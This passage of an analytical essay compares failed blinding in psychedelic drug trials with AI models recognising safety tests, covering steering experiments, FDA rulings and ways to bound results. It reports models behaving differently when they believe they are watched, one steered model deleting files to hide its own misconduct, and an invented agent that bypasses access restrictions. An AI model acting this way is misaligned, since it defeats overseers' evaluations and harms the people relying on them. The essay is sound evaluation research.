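Tim Hua and colleagues could check their result because they had trained the model themselves to add type hints to its code when it takes the situation for a test. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, steering along the direction between evaluation and deployment made the model act more as it would in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a sign of testing.

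Researchers don't know what an ordinary model would have done if it had not recognised the test, but here they did, because the trained model writes fewer type hints in deployment. Type hints also have nothing to do with ethics, so a direct effect on refusal cannot explain the change. A less specific effect, such as a general drift towards simpler code, might explain it. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model for type hints and seeing whether it still supplies them.

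The experiment shows that steering can recover deployment behaviour when researchers have designed one simple habit to depend on test awareness. It is weaker evidence about habits that nobody designed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Hua's method to an ordinary Nemotron model and found that suppressing awareness barely changed its self-preservation score, while strengthening awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Before steering, only 0.8% of the model's responses contained words suggesting awareness, so there may have been little to suppress.

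Steering may also be less effective than prompting. Donnelly and colleagues found that no steering vector worked as well as adding a line to the prompt of the model that marks recognised tests with the symbol §. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation worked much better than telling it that it was in deployment, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. If so, contrasting "tested" with "deployed" may also be a poor way to derive a steering vector.

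### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that researchers steered the model shortly before its release by weakening 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were features, including the one for fake or suspicious content that had strengthened during training. The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

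The experiment began with 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence from an audit. Without steering, the model mentioned a test in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Weakening any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these mentions. Weakening some of them also increased misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most, still below the rate of about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

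The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, or one to a few runs. In scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero, but the model had mentioned a test in only 10% of those, so there was less stated awareness to remove. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly and in some cases misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4.

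A single run can be hard to interpret. In one scenario, the model learns that a compliance scan will expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the files first without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When the direction for testing was weakened, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. The model may have refused originally in part because it recognised the test without saying so. But Anthropic also considers it possible that steering pushed the model into carrying out every action on offer, or damaged its reasoning.

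The researchers also looked for the same link without steering. They ran each of the 100 scenarios ten times on the earlier version, and the four features they checked weakly predicted misbehaviour in runs where the model had not mentioned a test. So the features probably influence the model's ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation comes from something else.

### Opposite effects in three open models

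In other models, awareness of being tested seems to make behaviour worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' weights instead of their activations in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (later retitled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*). They trained a probe on passages of reasoning that did or did not mention a test, found the 800 rows of weights closest to the probe's direction, and shifted those rows towards or away from it.

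The edits greatly changed what the models wrote. On a benchmark of harmful requests, QwQ-32B originally showed awareness of being tested in 22.9% of its responses, and the edits lowered this to zero or raised it to 54.7%. To measure behaviour, Abdelnabi and Salem gave the model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a named university, and counted how often it used the tool provided.

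| Model | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Edits that lowered awareness of being tested made Qwen3-32B twice as likely to carry out a harmful task but made QwQ-32B less likely to. One plausible reason is that the edits also changed how often the models recognised that names and websites were made up. A model may see no harm in forging a transcript if it concludes that nothing is real, and all three models were already more willing to do so when the university was called "Test University". But if a model thinks somebody is checking whether it refuses, it has a reason to refuse.

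Abdelnabi and Salem infer from the Qwen3 result that hidden awareness had been holding back harmful behaviour. The table only partly supports this. Lowering awareness increased harmful behaviour, as they would predict, but raising awareness also increased it slightly, when it should have reduced it. Since edits in both directions increased harmful behaviour, they may simply be damaging the model's safety training. The edits away from awareness were also up to five times as strong as those towards it (coefficients of up to 0.35 and 0.07). The paper's main text describes no comparison with random edits and no check that the models could still do other tasks.

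### When steering acts on refusal directly

A steering direction may overlap with the one for refusal, even when the two seem unrelated. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards traits such as openness could interfere with safety behaviour.

Feng and colleagues' experiments, from November 2026, are the best attempt so far to measure the overlap. The researchers looked for neurons in QwQ-32B that behaved differently in sentences mentioning a test than in other sentences from the same chains of thought. They then held each of these neurons at its average value from the other sentences. Holding the neurons there could lower refusals by removing remarks that the final answer would have built on, by weakening awareness that the model hadn't put into words, or by changing a refusal signal that the same neurons happen to carry.

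To isolate the refusal signal, the researchers derived a refusal direction by comparing prompts the model usually refused with prompts it usually answered. They then repeated the experiment while restoring the part of the neurons' output that lay along this direction. The results below are for 440 unsafe requests, each run three times, with 10,000 neurons suppressed.

| Condition | Refusal rate |
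|---|---|
| No change | 59.7% |
| Neurons suppressed | 54.0% |
| Neurons suppressed, refusal signal restored | 57.3% |

Of the total fall of 5.7 points, 3.3 disappeared when the researchers restored the refusal signal, so that part was a direct effect on refusal. Missing remarks explained about 0.2 points. The other 2.2 points came from weaker unverbalised awareness or other changes inside the model, which the method cannot separate. Crediting the whole fall to awareness would more than double its estimated effect, and would inflate it further if other changes caused some of the 2.2 points.

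The same suspicion applies to ordinary steering. Feng and colleagues applied Hua's method to QwQ-32B on a set of harmful agent tasks. Refusals fell from 31.0% to 23.1%, but remarks about tests fell only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Either the steering weakened unstated awareness, or much of its effect on refusals had little to do with awareness.

The exact shares come from one model and one benchmark, and a single direction may not capture everything that leads a model to refuse. But the result is a good reason for other testers to measure this direct effect before interpreting a change in refusals.

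### Random directions, capability checks and dose curves

The first control is to steer by the same amount in a random direction. Anthropic did this with ten random features and saw smaller drops in stated awareness and no misbehaviour. This counts against the idea that any strong push makes the model misbehave, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of random features caused misbehaviour, a sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time. Anthropic also matched the size of the random features to that of its other features, but not to that of the four directions from contrasting prompts, one of which produced the deleted files.

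Random directions can also have an effect. In the probe experiment by Feng and colleagues described earlier, suppressing 30,000 random neurons lowered the probe's reading on prompts about half as much as suppressing the selected neurons did.

A random direction is also a weak comparison, because it doesn't represent any particular concept. Testers should add directions for related concepts, such as caution or wanting to please. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, steering with features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming, so a direction's label is a poor guide to what else the direction changes. *SteerCheck* (2026) builds its comparison direction by the same procedure as the original but with randomised signs, and measures how much of the original remains in it.

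Capability checks show whether the model still works. With 30,000 neurons suppressed, QwQ-32B scored 83.9% on a mathematics benchmark, down from 84.0%, and its scores on science questions and instruction-following hardly changed. Feng and colleagues used only 100 questions from each benchmark and ran them twice, so they could have missed a small decline. Anthropic removed garbled transcripts, but this would not catch a model that writes fluently and has stopped thinking about consequences. A better check for a test of misconduct would be an equally long, harmless task in which the model has to notice a problem and report it.

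The strength of steering matters as much as its direction. Feng and colleagues got coherent reasoning at strengths of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 but not at 2.4. Zhuang and Aranguri, who steered Qwen3-32B both towards and away from awareness, had to filter out rare hallucinated remarks about tests when they steered towards it at 0.6. Testing a single strength can therefore mislead, and so can choosing the strength with the largest effect. Anthropic tuned its strengths by hand to make effects as visible as possible without breaking the model, which is reasonable when searching for problems but tends to exaggerate their size. Testers who want to estimate that size should set the strength using separate prompts.

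A dose curve can also show which effect appears first as the dose increases. The next table gives the full curve for the earlier experiment, which used questions where QwQ-32B never mentioned a test.

| Neurons suppressed | Change in refusals | Difference from random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 points | −0.5 points |
| 5,000 | −3.1 points | −1.4 points |
| 10,000 | −5.5 points | −4.1 points |
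| 20,000 | −9.3 points | −9.7 points |
| 30,000 | −10.1 points | −8.1 points |

On other questions, suppressing 5,000 neurons removed nearly all remarks about tests. Refusals kept falling as the number of suppressed neurons rose well beyond that, so the further suppression was mostly doing something other than removing the remarks. On the agent tasks, suppressing 1,000 neurons cut the remarks sharply while refusals stayed near their usual level. A tester who wants to change stated awareness and little else should keep the number of suppressed neurons low.

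Steering in the opposite direction is an easy further check. If awareness of being tested makes a model behave better, strengthening that awareness should improve its behaviour, unless the model already behaves almost perfectly.

Testers could also borrow the best feature of Hua's experiment without training a special model. They would choose an ordinary behaviour whose rate in deployment they already know and check whether steering moves the test result towards that rate. Even perfect steering might not match it exactly, because steering would also remove the suspicion that the model sometimes has in real use. In the earlier worked example with unsafe acts, perfect steering would produce a rate of 7%, while users would experience 6.5%.

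## Deciding what a result is worth when subjects could tell

No remedy described so far reliably stops subjects from recognising the treatment or the test, so someone eventually has to act on a result that recognition may have distorted. Drug regulators have a legal standard for doing this, but AI developers and outside testers have none, and their practice is still unsettled.

### What American law requires

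Since 1962, US law has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug works before they can sell it. Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2025) cites the historian Matthew Oram, who argues that this law slowed psychedelic research well before drug enforcement stopped it. Regulators began to expect double-blind trials, which were almost impossible to run with psychedelics.

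The evidence normally has to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Under the FDA's regulations, such a study must allow a valid comparison with a control, and the researchers must take adequate measures to minimise bias among participants, observers and analysts. The regulations mention blinding only as an example of such a measure. They also accept several kinds of control, including a lower dose, another active drug and, where outcomes are objective and the placebo effect is negligible, no treatment. Failed blinding therefore does not automatically break the rules, but FDA reviewers must decide whether the researchers' other measures were enough.

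The FDA first explained how it would apply this standard to psychedelics in a 2023 draft guidance, *Psychedelic Drugs*, which does not bind companies. The agency called an inert placebo problematic, for the reasons already described, but said it makes side effects easier to interpret. It suggested combining trials with different weaknesses, for example a placebo-controlled trial and a trial of low, middle and high doses. It also recommended raters who know neither the treatment nor the visit number, and preferred that the person who sits with a participant during dosing not deliver the later therapy.

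Compass's two phase 3 trials closely match the suggested combination. The trial without a placebo still carries the risk that disappointment makes people worse, because people who feel nothing after 1 mg of psilocybin and know that others got 25 mg can be disappointed too. The FDA went too far in describing that trial as free of this risk.

### Why the FDA refused MDMA

Many accounts attribute the 2024 refusal to approve MDMA to unblinding. *Super Placebo Psychedelics*, an essay in Notice & Comment by the researcher Julia Etkin and the law professor Christopher Robertson, reports that about 90% of participants given MDMA correctly identified it. The essay argues that this made it nearly impossible for regulators to separate the drug's effect from the effect of expectation.

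In June 2024, the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 1 against recommending MDMA-assisted therapy for PTSD, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Lykos' MDMA-Assisted PTSD Therapy After Negative Adcomm* (2024). They were particularly worried about unblinding and about how the trials had selected participants. Lykos, the applicant, replied that there was "a very low likelihood" that unblinding could adequately explain the effect, Clinical Trials Arena reported.

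The FDA sent its refusal letter on 9 August 2024 and published it on 4 September 2025, according to HCPLive (2025). The letter gives a different emphasis. Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics' MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)* lists three problems that prevented approval, and unblinding is not one of them:

- Lykos had not collected "positive" adverse events, meaning effects such as euphoria that participants may enjoy but that suggest a potential for abuse. Inspectors also found unreported adverse events for at least two trial sites.
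- The data did not show how long the benefit lasts or how doctors should use MDMA for a chronic illness.
- Too many participants had taken MDMA before.

The last of these overlaps with unblinding, because people familiar with the drug are more likely to recognise it and to expect a benefit, as the FDA later noted in its final guidance. So unblinding probably counted against MDMA indirectly, but the letter does not support the claim that the FDA refused the drug simply because blinding had failed.

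Rick Doblin, who founded the organisation that began this MDMA research, objects to the decision on other grounds. According to BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out*, he points out that the FDA acknowledged receiving an amendment from Lykos but did not review it before refusing approval. He also says that lasting benefit had never been a condition of approval. He has a fair point about timing, because the FDA's draft guidance, which advises measuring the effect at 12 weeks, appeared only after the late-stage trials had ended. But a regulator still needs data on how long the benefit lasts to tell doctors whether and when to repeat a treatment.

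### The 2026 guidance and the psilocybin applications

The FDA issued its final guidance on 13 July 2026. Its most important addition to the draft on failed blinding is that results should be "strongly persuasive and robust across study endpoints" to overcome the biases that unblinding may introduce. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA's New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026) concludes that this wording in effect raises the standard for proving that a drug works.

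Agreement across endpoints is weaker evidence when the same bias can affect all of them. Suppose patients who can tell they received the drug become hopeful, and so rate their mood, sleep and anxiety as 20% better. All three endpoints will then overstate the drug's benefit. Agreement is more convincing between measures that hope affects differently, such as a patient's questionnaire answers and the number of days they went to work.

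The FDA also recommends asking participants about their expectations before randomisation and at the end of treatment, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026). Asking on the evening of the dose would also help, as explained earlier.

Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Psychedelics* that the final guidance also advises against overrepresenting people who have taken psychedelics before. Mezher (2026) reports in *FDA to consider 'innovative approaches' to psychedelic drug development* that senior FDA officials said in September that the agency is open to active comparators and lower doses as controls but may still expect a placebo-controlled trial.

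Psilocybin will be the first real test of this approach. Compass completed its application on 9 November 2026, as Kuntz reports, and hopes to launch the drug in the first half of 2027. The nonprofit Usona has also completed a psilocybin application, in its case for major depressive disorder, according to Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026). The FDA had not announced a decision on either application by 5 December 2026.

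Both companies hold vouchers for a faster review, and the target for Compass's review is one to two months. But the voucher programme has reportedly stalled. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), the agency has awarded no new vouchers since May, although the US health department maintains that the pilot continues. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) warns that the two applications may now face standard timelines.

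If the FDA refuses either drug, the public may not learn why, because the agency appears to have paused publication of its refusal letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). People argued for more than a year about the role of unblinding in the MDMA refusal without being able to read the letter.

### How much bias would it take?

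Failed blinding makes the size of a drug's effect unreliable, as critics say, but the estimate can still be useful if reviewers can put a limit on the error. If a trial finds an advantage of D points and unblinding could have added at most B points, the drug's advantage without that bias is at least D − B, apart from chance. Reviewers can therefore ask how large B would have to be to change their decision.

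In Goodwin's trial, 25 mg of psilocybin had an advantage of 6.6 points over 1 mg (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.2). If bias contributed 2 points, the interval becomes 0.9 to 8.2, which still favours the drug. If it contributed 3 points, the interval becomes −0.1 to 7.2, which includes zero. In the two phase 3 trials, where psilocybin's advantage was under 4 points, a bias of 4 points would account for the whole benefit.

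No trial has measured B for psilocybin, so its true value is unknown. The 1.3-point gap between open-label and blinded antidepressant trials is a rough comparison, but it was measured on a different depression scale and doesn't include any effect of disappointment in a control group. Patients also have higher hopes for psilocybin than for a familiar pill. A bias of 3 or 4 points is therefore plausible.

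A very large effect passes this test more easily. Rosenbaum (2024) reports in *Functional Unblinding in Pivotal Studies and the Future of Psychedelic Medicine* that one member of the MDMA panel said he had never seen such robust effect sizes. This is evidence for the drug, since hope would have to be unusually powerful to explain the whole effect. But hope may well be that powerful in people who have waited years for a treatment they have read about, so a large effect can't settle the matter without an independent estimate of B.

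### Is there a double standard?

Butler and colleagues argue from precedent that failed blinding should not automatically disqualify a drug. Surgeons know which operation they performed, and patients in a physiotherapy trial know which exercises they did. Regulators have also licensed many drugs with obvious effects, including opioids, stimulants and benzodiazepines. The closest precedent is esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that causes dissociation. Its makers added a bitter substance to the placebo to match the drug's taste, but this can't have hidden the dissociation, and regulators still approved the drug. Refusing psilocybin only because participants recognised it therefore seems like a double standard.

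The precedents show that a regulator can't consistently treat failed blinding alone as grounds for rejection, but not that psilocybin works or that the earlier decisions were right. If the esketamine trials overstated the drug's benefit, the remedy is to examine esketamine more closely.

A regulator can require a larger measured effect from psychedelics without applying a double standard, because bias may have added more to the result. Suppose the regulator wants to be confident that any new antidepressant has an advantage of at least 2 points. If bias could have added 1 point in a trial of an ordinary pill, the measured advantage must be at least 3 points. If bias could have added 4 points in a psychedelic trial, the measured advantage must be at least 6.

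The complaint is much stronger if the FDA makes this allowance for psychedelics but not for other drugs that participants recognise just as easily. At present the FDA would struggle to apply it evenly, because researchers check blinding in so few antidepressant trials. Requiring researchers in every psychiatric trial to ask participants which treatment they think they received would answer the complaint better than lowering the standard for psychedelics.

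### Durability, dose-response and objective outcomes

Defenders of psychedelics also argue that other evidence can make up for failed blinding. Their most common example is a benefit that lasts for months, because they assume that improvement caused by hope alone would fade sooner.

Three weeks of hope may lead someone to return to work, see friends again and stay well after the hope fades. Long follow-up also needs a control group throughout. In its 2023 draft, the FDA suggested a year of open-label follow-up, during which everyone may know what they have taken. The final version describes a better design, with blinded follow-up of typically 12 months and rules fixed in advance for repeating the treatment. King & Spalding note that those rules should account for whether participants seek treatment elsewhere. Disappointed people in the control arm may find other help, which would shrink the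 difference between the arms and make a real benefit look temporary.

The psilocybin figures published so far answer this only partly. Kuntz reports that 39% of the people given 25 mg in COMP006 improved by at least a quarter by week 6 and had a durable response through week 26. Like the COMP005 follow-up, this figure doesn't show how many people in the control group did the same.

A dose-response curve is weaker evidence, for the reasons given earlier, unless participants can't tell two of the doses apart.

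Etkin and Robertson put more weight on objective outcomes. They accept that patients will always recognise a psychedelic, so they want the FDA to require blinded raters and measures such as return to work, use of healthcare, physical activity recorded by a wearable and reports from people who know the patient. They warn that if the FDA rigidly insists on blinding patients, it could reject drugs that work only through a conscious experience.

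This is probably the best available compromise, but it deals with only part of the problem. Unblinding can distort a result by changing what patients report or how they actually feel and behave. Objective measures protect against false reports but don't remove the effect of hope, because a hopeful person may really go back to work. That is enough for a regulator who regards hope as part of the treatment, but not for one who wants to know the drug's separate effect. Reports from relatives are also less independent than they seem, since a relative has usually heard about the trip in detail.

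### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

AI testers have already faced a similar decision. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Anthropic's system card for the model reports that Apollo's preliminary tests found no new signs of serious misalignment, but that the model very often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. (This is the outside evaluator mentioned earlier in connection with Heidari and colleagues.)

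Apollo's decision to withhold a verdict was honest and probably right given the time it had. A reassuring report would have given developers and the public more confidence than the tests could justify. But a company that can't convince the FDA can't sell its drug, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. When developers don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, an evaluator that withholds a verdict protects its own reputation but does little to protect users.

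### Discarding, qualifying or bounding a result

One other option for an evaluator in Apollo's position is to report the result with its condition attached, for example "in runs the model took for tests, it committed unsafe acts 2% of the time". This is accurate and takes no extra work, but readers tend to drop the condition when they repeat the number, and they still can't tell from the result what to expect in deployment.

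Another option is to calculate how wrong the result could be. The invented model in the earlier worked example committed unsafe acts in 2% of the runs it recognised as tests, which were 80% of the total, and in 7% of the rest. Suppose the testers want to know its rate on the same prompts if it had recognised none of them. The unrecognised runs contribute 0.2 × 7%, or 1.4 points. Nobody saw what the model would have done in the other runs, where the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The limits are therefore

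1.4% + 0.8 × 0% = 1.4%,

1.4% + 0.8 × 100% = 81.4%.

With only this information, withholding a verdict is reasonable. But testers can narrow the range with assumptions and experiments. If they have good reason to think that recognition never makes this model behave worse, the lower limit rises to the measured 3.0%. If an experiment that removes the signs of a test shows that recognition lowers the rate by at most 8 points, the rate in the recognised runs would have been at most 10%, and the upper limit falls to

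1.4% + 0.8 × 10% = 9.4%.

The model may also have recognised some of the remaining runs as tests without showing it. Allowing for an 8-point effect in every run gives an upper limit of 11.0% (3.0% plus 8 percentage points).

A range of 3% to 11% is far more useful than no assessment, provided the report states the assumptions behind it. The range is based on the test's prompts, so it applies to deployment only if similar situations arise in real use.

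Evaluators can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as replayed conversations or monitoring of real use. Monitoring measures what developers care about, but a failure may already have done harm by the time anyone sees it. Like replay, monitoring needs a lot of data to catch rare failures. A monitor has to check about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

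Developers can reduce the danger by monitoring a small group of users, or their own staff, before a wider release. Drug regulators take a similar approach. Mezher reports that FDA officials would consider an initial approval based on about 12 weeks of benefit, with restrictions on use and further studies afterwards. This approach makes sense for a model only if the developer can restrict or withdraw it when monitoring finds a problem.

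Evaluators are justified in discarding a result when the range remains too wide to affect any decision and there is no time to narrow it. Even then, they should publish how often the model recognised the test and what they observed, so that others can continue the work.

### When a model misbehaves in a test it has recognised

Recognition usually weakens a good result more than a bad one. If a model knows that testers are looking for sabotage and sabotages the work anyway, it has misbehaved under conditions that should have encouraged good behaviour. Similarly, if participants in a drug trial know they have taken a hyped drug and still do no better than the control group, bias in the drug's favour can't explain the disappointing result.

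This reasoning fails if a model behaves worse because it treats everything in the test as invented, as may have happened with the transcripts from "Test University". A bad result may then be a poor guide to what the model would do to a real company.

Testers should first consider whether the harm depends on the situation being real. Working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous if the model wrote them for an imaginary user, because anyone can copy them. An agent that breaks out of its test environment is also just as dangerous if it believes everything outside is simulated too. In both cases the model's belief explains the failure but does not excuse it. Deleting an invented file is different, because deletion does harm only if the file is real.

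For acts of that kind, testers can read the model's reasoning for remarks that the scenario isn't real, though a model may believe this without writing it down. A better check is to rerun the scenario with the same temptation but more convincing evidence that the model's actions have consequences. If the misconduct disappears, the model probably misbehaved because it thought the scenario was fictional, but if it continues, testers have reason to take the original result seriously.

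Misconduct that occurs only when a model considers a situation unreal can still matter in deployment, because models sometimes mistake real use for a test. Suppose a model deletes files in 30% of the situations it considers unreal and never in others. If it wrongly considers 5% of comparable real situations unreal, it will delete real files in 1.5% of them (30% of 5%). A developer who dismissed the test result because the model recognised the test would miss this risk.

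### A reporting checklist

The table lists what an evaluator should report when a model may have recognised a test. All the entries in its right-hand column are invented. Trialists could use most of the headings, replacing guesses about tests with guesses about trial arms.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of real coding tasks blocked by an access restriction in which the agent bypasses it without asking |
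| Decision rule, fixed beforehand | Allow unsupervised use only if the rate is below 1% |
| Model and test | Release version of "Model M"; 50 scenarios, 20 runs each |
| Raw result | 30 bypasses in 1,000 runs (3.0%) |
| Recognition | Asked about transcripts that stop before the decision, the model answered "test" for 800 of 1,000 test runs and 50 of 500 similar real sessions |
| Unprompted remarks | 240 of 1,000 test runs mention a test |
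| Knowledge of the purpose | The model described the testers' aim correctly for 300 of 1,000 runs |
| Result by recognition | 16 of 800 recognised runs (2%) and 14 of 200 others (7%); a correlation only |
| Effect of recognition | Removing signs of a test raised the rate by 4 points (95% CI 0 to 8); a control edit raised it by 0.2 |
| Likely direction of error | The test makes the model look safer; no run mentions that the files are unreal |
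| Range and assumptions | 3% to 11% before sampling error, if the edit removed all recognition and real tasks resemble the scenarios |
| Other evidence | 20 bypasses in 400 blocked tasks during monitored staff use (5%, 95% CI about 3% to 8%) |
| Decision | Require human approval whenever the agent meets an access restriction |
| When to repeat | For each new version of the model, and if the scenarios become public |

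The range is wide, but the developer can act on it without knowing the exact rate, because even its lower end is well above the 1% limit. If the limit had been 15%, the test would have supported unsupervised use. A 5% limit would have been harder to judge, because it falls inside both the range from the test and the confidence interval from staff use. The developer would then have to keep the human approval step while it collected more data.
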